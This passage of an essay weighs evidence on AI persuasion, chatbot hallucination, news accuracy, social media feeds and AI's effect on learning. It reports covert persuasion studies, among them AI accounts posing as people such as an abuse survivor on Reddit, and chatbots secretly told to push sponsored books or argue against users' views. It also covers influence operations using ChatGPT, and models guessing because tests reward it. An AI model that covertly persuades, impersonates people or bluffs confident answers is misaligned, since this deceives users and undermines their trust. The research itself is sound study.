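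Nearly everyone outside the project condemned the experiment. Reddit's chief lawyer called it "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias wrote in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* that there was "no question" it was unethical. The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, according to eWEEK's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

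The main objection is that nobody had agreed to take part. The false identities made this worse, because a member who reconsidered an opinion about sexual violence after hearing from a supposed survivor was giving weight to an invented experience. This is close to what Leo means by the simulation of a human voice, although no audio was involved.

### Steering shoppers, with and without a label

Researchers can study covert persuasion more ethically by recruiting people who agree in advance to some deception. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) did this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22 percent picked a sponsored book, compared with 61 percent of those who asked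 a chatbot instructed to promote them.

When the chatbot also had instructions to hide what it was doing, the share fell to 41 percent, but only about 15 percent of these people noticed any bias. Downplaying the other books, by adding caveats or describing them flatly, seemed to work better than praising the sponsored ones. This is hard to notice for someone who doesn't know the books. People also chose sponsored books more often when the chatbot tailored its descriptions to them, so personalization may matter more for tastes than for politics.

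This is the best evidence that chatbots can persuade covertly. The stakes were low, since the books cost $10 or less and most people had no strong reason to prefer one over another. But people often ask chatbots for advice on things they know little about, including much more expensive purchases.

Labels did little to protect people. Some participants were warned that the chatbot would promote certain books and saw "Sponsored" next to each one, yet 56 percent still chose a sponsored book. The difference from the unlabeled version was too small to rule out chance. Telling people that they are talking to an AI doesn't seem to help much either. Lin's participants knew this and their views still shifted, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labeling messages as AI-generated does not make them less persuasive. These findings weaken the case for Leo's request that media companies mark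 AI-made content, at least as a defense against persuasion. Labels can still matter for other reasons, such as letting people decide whether to talk to a machine.

### Bots, fake journalists and virtual influencers

Leo also writes that people scrolling through their feeds can't easily tell whether they are dealing with humans, "bots" or "virtual influencers", and that these automated agents influence public debate. A bot is an account run by software. A virtual influencer is a computer-generated character with a social media following, typically used by its owners for advertising. Some are openly artificial, such as Lil Miquela, who has appeared in fashion campaigns, while others are presented as real people.

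On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two campaigns of this kind, one Russian and one Iranian, which it described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The Russian operators ran a supposed research organization in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They seem to have controlled it through an invented person called Mia Clark, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

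The organization employed local people who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians and who seem to have written much of what it published themselves, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to fake leaked documents.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). They also used ChatGPT to write many social media comments, which drew little attention.

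Some of the Russian stories spread, and a few prompted official denials. OpenAI put the operation in Category 5, the second-highest level on a scale of how far a campaign reaches, and had never before disrupted one at that level. But NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI found campaigns that got false stories into established media reached more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. The automated commenters, which are closest to what Leo describes, were among the least successful parts of these operations, while the fake journalists did better because editors trusted them.

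OpenAI can only report on campaigns it caught using its products, so better-hidden ones may have been more successful. Bots may also become more persuasive as they hold conversations instead of only posting comments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to exchange messages with voters.

### From the laboratory to everyday use

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic they hadn't chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice and other common features, and 3,160 registered voters in three American states spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some people's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against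 their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions limited this to conversations where the subject came up naturally, and to once per conversation. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion shifted people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a vote on the question, the open conversation would have shifted the result by an estimated 21 percentage points and the secret persuasion by 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

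One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. Another reason is that a passing remark to someone asking about a household budget persuades less than ten minutes of open argument does. The instructions raised the share of people who got at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those people, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

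The chatbot wasn't entirely covert either, since people with the secretly persuasive version were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably persuade more people but also be easier to catch. Suspicion may also limit the effect. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by DiGiuseppe and Robison in which models were less persuasive when people saw them as politically biased.

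These results don't rule out more effective methods. The researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. They also tested only one policy. The e-book experiment suggests that the danger is greatest when someone asks a chatbot what to choose, but people seldom ask for such advice about politics. In one week of September 2026, requests for voting recommendations made up about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude. Even a small effect could decide a very close election, but only if it lasted despite advertising, news and arguments with relatives.

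### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Persuasion by chatbots can also do good, though Leo discusses it only as a threat. In a 2024 experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 then replied to that evidence over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. Velez and colleagues report an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials of such conversations. That is larger than the effect they found for an open conversation about basic income.

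The conversations were usefully personalized because the model responded to each person's own reasons. Few friends have the patience, or know enough about the melting point of steel, to do the same with a determined believer in a 9/11 conspiracy. Such conversations also don't need to be covert, since a chatbot can say that it disagrees and explain why.

LLMs can persuade people of false claims as well as true ones. Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 that LLMs can talk people into believing conspiracy theories.

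## The charge that AI presents probability as knowledge

Chatbots get many facts wrong when they argue a case, but they also invent things when they aren't asked to persuade anyone. Leo XIV blames the way they work. He writes that systems that pass off statistical probability as knowledge give people "at best" approximations of the truth, and sometimes outright hallucinations.

### Why a likely sentence can be false

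Suppose someone asks an LLM for the capital of Australia. The model might give "Canberra" a probability of 94 percent and "Sydney" 4 percent, because people write the correct sentence far more often than the mistaken one. Now suppose they ask when a little-known parish priest was born, and his birthday appears nowhere in the training text. After "He was born on", nearly all the probability goes to dates, since dates usually follow those words. But nothing in that text favors a particular date, so each gets about 0.3 percent. The software picks one anyway. The resulting answer has a 364 in 365 chance of being wrong, but it is as fluent and sounds as sure as the answer about Canberra.

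In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. They also prove that a model trained to match human text will produce some falsehoods even if that text contains none.

Their proof compares writing answers with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones:

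error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

Here V/E is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, and δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are overall. In the priest's case, a model with no information misjudges half of an equal mix of true and false birthdays. With one right date, 364 wrong ones and δ at zero, the formula gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7 percent, which is almost exactly the chance of a wrong guess.

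A model trained on many birthdays does better, but if 20 percent of them appear exactly once in the training text, it should still get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing. If 20 of the 100 birds in a birdwatcher's notebook belong to species she has seen only once, there is roughly a 20 percent chance that the next bird will be of a species she has never seen.

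These results cover only the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable, since a program could answer some questions using a list of facts and a calculator and say "I don't know" to everything else. Developers could in principle train chatbots to do the same.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues think chatbots keep guessing because developers judge them by tests that are scored like school exams. A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of getting a point, while one that answers "I don't know" gets none. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for that answer.

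OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older model ranks first by correct answers, but if each correct answer earned a point and each wrong answer lost one, it would score −51 per 100 questions and the newer model −4.

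The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, a model gains on average by guessing only when it is more than 75 percent sure. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports a test of this on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose. But at penalties of three and nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time. Scores improved when each model answered twice and declined if its answers disagreed.

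*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but don't measure how much each contributes. Developers also choose their own training rewards, whatever the public rankings reward. Training can probably make models more cautious. An earlier attempt to make models adjust to a stated level of confidence failed, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method that lets them learn to do so.

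All this supports Leo's choice of the Italian verb *spacciare*, to pass something off. Probability is a respectable form of knowledge when the speaker presents it as probability, as a weather forecaster does. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions at first closely matched how often it was right, but the later training OpenAI used to turn it into a product made them a less accurate measure of its uncertainty.

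### How often chatbots get the news wrong

The largest study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters put 30 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They judged 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45 percent. One question was "Who is the Pope?" In late May 2025, nearly three weeks after Leo's election, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer, and Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer.

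The 45 percent figure counts answers with any significant problem, not just false ones. The most common problem was sourcing, such as a citation that didn't support the claim, which affected 31 percent of all answers and 72 percent of Gemini's. Significant accuracy problems affected 20 percent, the figure closest to Leo's complaint. The judges worked for broadcasters that compete with chatbots for audiences, and they tested free versions that are now a year and a half old. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with any significant problem had already fallen from 51 to 37 percent in about six months, though inaccuracy fell only from 31 to 25 percent.

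The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. It was still quoting the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

Other groups have tested newer chatbots. In May 2026 the research company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of answers about elections, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). It also reported a 90 percent failure rate, but that figure counts bias and poor choice of sources as well as factual errors. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports better results. The British charity asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, and many of the answers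 were reliable. The chatbots' mistakes were typically outdated facts or rules for one part of the United Kingdom applied to all of it.

These percentages show that errors on news and public affairs are still common, even though the same companies' models now solve research problems in mathematics. They don't form a trend, because the groups asked different questions and counted different things.

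### What search and citations change

A chatbot that searches the web can look up the priest's birthday instead of guessing it, but it can also find a false answer and repeat it. The company NewsGuard regularly asks chatbots about false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, as chatbots gained access to the web, the share of answers repeating the falsehood rose from 18 to 35 percent, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31 percent to zero.

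The share of answers in which the chatbot neither refused nor repeated the claim also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. Excluding refusals, the share of false answers rose from 26 to 35 percent, so accuracy fell much less than a doubling of false answers would suggest. For someone who would otherwise have believed a rumor, a chatbot that always answers may even be better than one that sometimes refuses.

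It is more useful to compare chatbots with ordinary search than with perfection. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They also failed less often than search engines, which NPR counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Google objected that such questions are rare, and a test built from propaganda is indeed weak evidence of accuracy on everyday questions about recipes or train times.

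Citations let readers check AI answers, but only if they open the links. According to NPR, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and only a small fraction were fabricated. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they open the links.

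### Whose outlook a model carries

Leo also says that models reflect their builders' worldview and reproduce the prejudices in their data. Two NewsGuard audits make it possible to examine these two influences separately.

Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 AI tools on ten false claims favorable to China. The tools repeated the claims 24 percent of the time in English and 33 percent in Mandarin. The makers were the same, so the difference came from the sources and systems the tools use in each language. A study in *Nature*, described by NPR, found that models also gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders in Chinese than in English, and that the effect extended to other countries with little press freedom.

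The second audit compared Chinese and Western chatbots. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 percent of the time, against 24 percent for ten Western ones. Leo writes that models can "impose" their builders' ways of thinking, but the bias here was mostly one of omission. The Chinese chatbots failed mainly because they often refused to discuss subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

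Chatbot bias doesn't always favor the people one would expect. A study covered in Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) found that chatbots criticize Western leaders more readily than authoritarian ones. This more likely comes from the training data than from the outlook of Western AI companies, because newspapers in democracies print a great deal of criticism of their own governments.

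The clearest evidence of social prejudice is older. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Hofmann and colleagues showed that LLMs matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although the prompts never mentioned race. Later training had taught the models to speak well of Black people when asked about them directly, but it had not removed this association. Developers may have reduced the association since then, but a polite answer to a direct question wouldn't prove that they had.

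### Proofs that are not approximations

The words "at best" are harder to defend than the rest of Leo's sentence, because even an ordinary answer can be exactly right. If a chatbot says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the answer is true however the software produced it. Leo could reply that a correct guess is still not knowledge, a distinction Plato draws in the *Meno*. Socrates says there that a man who guesses the right road to Larissa will get there as surely as one who knows it, but that true opinions are not worth much until reasons tie them down.

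AI systems can now also give reasons for their answers. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on a certain infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of that space into itself. The paper constructs one that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026).

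A proof checker is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. It doesn't estimate how plausible the step is, and it applies the same rules whether a person or an LLM wrote the proof. People still need to confirm that the formal statement matches the question they meant to ask, but once they have, the result is exact.

In October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). A formula with the wrong sign can look as convincing as the right one. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. For the rest, readers have to rely on people to find the mistakes,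 and the three withdrawals don't show how many remain.

Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that the manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them. A method that fails on about nine problems out of ten can still produce knowledge if someone can reliably pick out the successes. Once people have checked an answer, how far they can trust it therefore doesn't depend on how the system generated it.

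Leo's own advice depends on this distinction. Near the end of the message he tells people to "always employ external validation of the sources provided by AI systems", but checking would be pointless if the answers could never be more than approximations. He would have been more accurate to say that these systems present unverified claims in the tone of verified ones.

### When nobody is there to report

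To establish how many people died in an earthquake, somebody has to go there, count the dead or ask those who counted them, and compare the accounts. A proof checker cannot establish the number. Leo also connects verification with reporting from the field when he writes that unchecked sources and the crisis in field reporting together feed disinformation.

The EBU and BBC results fit his argument. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 percent of answers about the death toll of the 2025 Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll kept changing, and chatbots mixed reports from different days. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, provides more direct evidence. According to NPR, the paper found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable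 sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

Leo doesn't blame AI for the crisis in reporting, and he seems right not to, since reporting was in decline long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Pew Research Center counted about 71,000 newsroom jobs at American newspapers in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020. The country lost nearly 40 percent of its newspapers in the two decades to 2025, according to Northwestern University's journalism school. Reporting from war zones has also become more dangerous. The Committee to Protect Journalists recorded at least 124 deaths of journalists and media workers in 2024, then its highest count on record.

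Chatbots may be adding to the problems of news organizations. The *Financial Times* has said that 25 to 30 percent fewer readers reach it through search, and the EBU and BBC think AI answers may be keeping people from news sites. If so, chatbots are taking income from the newsrooms whose reporting they rely on. Errors in AI summaries can also damage trust in a newspaper that got the story right. In a BBC survey, 42 percent of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained mistakes. Trust in news across the countries in the Reuters Institute's annual survey fell to 37 percent in 2026, its lowest level since 2015, but the survey doesn't show how much of that is due to AI.

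Good reporting can improve chatbots. Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once the articles enter its training data. But this doesn't always happen, or at least not quickly. Full Fact (2026) found that several models repeated false claims even after it had published articles correcting them.

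## Social media feeds, reliance on AI and the loss of independent thought

A published correction helps only people who think about it, and Leo XIV fears that technology is weakening the habit of thinking. Under the heading "Do not renounce your ability to think", he blames engagement algorithms first and then uncritical trust in AI as a "friend" or "oracle".

Leo says there is "abundant evidence" that social media algorithms reward quick emotion and penalize reflection. He adds that they enclose people in bubbles and increase polarization. The evidence is good on emotion, thin on bubbles and mixed on polarization.

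### How a feed ranks two posts

To score a post, an engagement algorithm multiplies the predicted probability (*p*) of each kind of response by a weight (*w*) that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Twitter's algorithm used ten such predictions in April 2023, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The table uses four of them, with the weights Twitter published that spring. It applies them to invented probabilities for two posts about the same town, a long explanation of its budget and a one-line attack on its mayor.

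| Response | Weight | Budget explanation | Attack on the mayor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 2% |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 4% |
| Open the post and stay two minutes | 10 | 2% | 1% |
| **Score** | | **0.33** | **0.68** |

The attack scores twice as high, although the user is more than twice as likely to like the explanation. This is because a reply counts 27 times as much as a like, and people reply when they are annoyed. If a reply counted only as much as a repost, the explanation would rank first, so the order depends on the weight Twitter chose to give replies.

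The formula doesn't measure emotion or subtract points for reflection, and Twitter gave a post substantial credit when people stayed with it for two minutes. "Penalize" is therefore a little too strong, but a post that makes someone put the phone down and think earns fewer points than one that starts a quarrel. Twitter, which renamed itself X in July 2023, has since changed its system.

### Anger and bubbles

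Milli and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023 to find out what Twitter's algorithm amplified. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers compared them with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was large, at 0.75 standard deviations. Readers also felt somewhat worse about their opponents after reading the selected tweets.

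Users rated the political tweets Twitter's algorithm picked as less worth seeing than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site. This weakens the defense that platforms only give people what they want, and it is good evidence for Leo's view that engagement algorithms profit from quick reactions that people wouldn't endorse on reflection. However, the study covered one platform at one moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

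The same study casts doubt on his account of bubbles. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. People's stated preferences seem to create a tighter bubble than the algorithm does, though there were only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included more civil opponents.

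Research on other platforms also found a smaller role for the algorithm. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) note in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. On YouTube, people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Facebook feeds are more one-sided. Nyhan and colleagues reported in 2023 that about half of what a typical American user saw there came from like-minded sources. When they cut this content by about a third for three months around the 2020 election, none of the political attitudes they measured changed detectably.

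Leo's phrase "bubbles of easy consensus and easy outrage" describes two rather different things, because easy consensus depends on the other side being absent, while people who are outraged need a steady supply of news about what the other side has done.

### Whether feeds polarize people

The largest experiments on polarization come from the same 2020 project, which academics ran with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Guess and colleagues gave tens of thousands of users a chronological feed instead of the usual one. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but after three months they were no less polarized than users who kept the usual feed. Critics later pointed out that Meta had taken emergency measures against unreliable news around the election, so the usual feed may have shown less of it than normal.

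Hostile posts seem to affect how people feel about their political opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this on 1,256 American X users in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which *Science* published in 2025 under a different title. In the summer before the 2024 election, participants installed a browser extension that used an LLM to score each political post in their feeds on eight signs of partisan hostility or contempt for democracy. For a week, the extension moved the worst posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

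People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of rising animosity in American politics. That comparison makes the change sound larger than it is, and the uncertainty range for the warming runs from almost nothing to four degrees. The researchers took the final measurement the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted. Anger and sadness shifted by about four or five points while people were scrolling, but a survey at the end found no significant difference.

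This tested hostile posts, not engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues found that engagement algorithms amplify hostility, which would connect the two. But Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts in general got more than non-political posts.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested X's actual algorithm by paying 4,965 American users to keep to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching the algorithm on or off had no detectable effect on hostility between the parties or on party loyalty.

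Switching to the algorithm did make opinions on current issues more conservative. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican priorities such as crime and immigration, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president. Switching the algorithm off did not change these opinions, probably because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it.

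That would also help explain the Meta results, since Guess and colleagues could only remove the algorithm for people who had already used it for years. In a summary on the University of St.Gallen's website, the researchers suggest that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identity, which might take much longer than seven weeks to change. So lasting polarization remains possible, but the best experiments haven't found it.

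The experiments could also have missed such an effect because they changed only the participants' feeds. If politicians notice that insults spread further and write more of them, those insults also reach people with chronological feeds, and the two groups look the same. Leo may be right about society as a whole for reasons that such experiments can't detect. His claim that feeds "reduce our ability to listen and think critically" has even less evidence behind it, because none of these researchers tested how well people reason.

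### What people can do when the AI is gone

Leo's claim about AI is easier to test. Researchers let some people work with a chatbot, take it away, and then compare how well they do alone with how well the others do.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. It ran in the autumn of 2023, in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15 percent of the semester's mathematics, according to PsyPost. One group practiced with textbooks and notes. A second also had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which gave hints written by teachers and avoided giving solutions.

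During practice, grades were 48 percent higher with GPT Base than with textbooks alone, and 127 percent higher with GPT Tutor. The students then took an exam without AI, and those who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than those who had used only textbooks. GPT Tutor prevented most of this harm, but its users' higher practice grades didn't lead to better exam grades.

GPT-4 sometimes gave the students wrong answers, which might account for part of the loss. Wrong answers can't explain the results of Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, because they gave their assistant, GPT-5, the correct solutions. In their main experiment, American adults worked through 11 fraction problems, with or without the assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems. People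 who had used it solved 71 percent of these, compared with 77 percent for the others. In a similar experiment on reading comprehension, the figures were 76 and 89 percent.

An earlier version of the fractions experiment found a much bigger gap, 57 to 74 percent, but it excluded people who solved too few practice problems. Weak participants with AI could meet that requirement by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the study than weak participants without it. Liu and colleagues noticed the flaw and fixed it by testing participants before the AI became available.

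They also conclude that AI makes people give up sooner, because former AI users skipped more questions. The difference was clear in reading (8 percent against 1 percent) but could have been chance in the better fractions experiment (10 percent against 7 percent). Because pay didn't depend on right answers, people who had just lost a helpful assistant may have skipped problems out of irritation rather than because they had become less able to persist.

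How people used the AI seems to matter a great deal. In the main fractions experiment, the 61 percent who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had access. The groups had done about equally well before the AI became available. But people chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect how much they cared.

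In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026), working with Anthropic, found a similar pattern among 52 programmers. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write all the code. Afterward, everyone took a quiz without help. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, InfoQ (2026) reported, and the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The AI group didn't save a significant amount of time, since some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

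Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they did.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
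| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

Each row covers only two to seven people, so the exact scores mean little, and better programmers may ask better questions. But the difference between people who asked to understand and people who asked to finish the task matches what Liu and colleagues found. It also fits Leo's wording, since he objects to "naive and unquestioning" reliance on AI but grants that it can be a useful assistant.

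### The MIT essay study

The best-known research on this subject is also among the weakest. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write short essays using ChatGPT, a search engine or neither, while electrodes on their heads recorded brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, or coordination of activity between parts of the brain. They also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 people swapped conditions, and those who gave up ChatGPT still showed reduced connectivity. Kosmyna and colleagues called these effects "cognitive debt".

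*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) lists the problems with the MIT study. By their calculation, the study needed about 159 participants. The MIT team ran up to a thousand statistical tests on the brain recordings without explaining clearly how it had guarded against chance findings. Two parts of its paper also report the same fourth-session result in opposite directions. People who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that cognitive debt grows with the amount of help.

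Kosmyna has warned against reading too much into the results. She told Scientific American, in *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, that they showed "no stupidity, no brain on vacation". More connectivity isn't necessarily better, she said, because it can also mean that someone is working inefficiently or is overwhelmed. The finding that people remember little of a text they didn't really write still stands, but it hardly required measuring brain activity.

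### When AI improves learning

Ordinary ChatGPT can also help people learn. For *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use AI, and that half scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken straight afterward without help. The difference is 0.27 standard deviations, enough to lift an average student above about 61 percent of the comparison group. A week later, the advantage was still 5.1 points.

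These students probably gained where the Turkish students lost partly because the tasks differed. People learn fractions by doing them, so an AI that does the work removes the practice they need. Learning about gene editing mostly involves reading, and here the AI took over some of the writing. Students with access to it spent 12 percent less time writing and 10 percent more reading and searching. They also knew that a test was coming and that their performance affected their pay, which gave them a reason to use the AI to understand the material.

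Even so, the results depended on how students used ChatGPT. About half of the AI users mainly used it for explanations, and they kept their gains in test scores a week later. About a third had it do the work, and their essays were better only while they had access to it. Stronger students tended to gain more than weaker ones, so AI could widen the gap.

Other trials have had mixed results. Contractor and Reyes describe one in which 572 students in Nottingham studied Esperanto for a little over half an hour. Access to ChatGPT made no difference to their exam results, with or without brief advice on how to learn from it. In another, 95 undergraduates reviewed engineering material. Those who used AI with a structured method for asking questions scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those who had only lecture slides, while those who used AI without the method gained almost nothing. Because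 the trial was small and the effect large, a repeat would probably find a smaller effect.

The more promising approach is to build the guidance into the software. Google and the education company Eedi had human tutors supervise an AI that helped 165 pupils in five British schools with mathematics. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), the pupils did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. The tutors could rewrite every message before it was sent, so the arrangement was more like a human tutor using AI drafts than a pupil using a chatbot alone.

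University teachers have also built their own AI tools. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) describes several, including a tutor that withholds final answers and a programming partner that explains errors but won't write graded code. These are among the "powerful tools" Leo hopes people will use wisely. They work by refusing some of a student's requests, though a student in a hurry can always open another chatbot instead.

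### Effects over the long run

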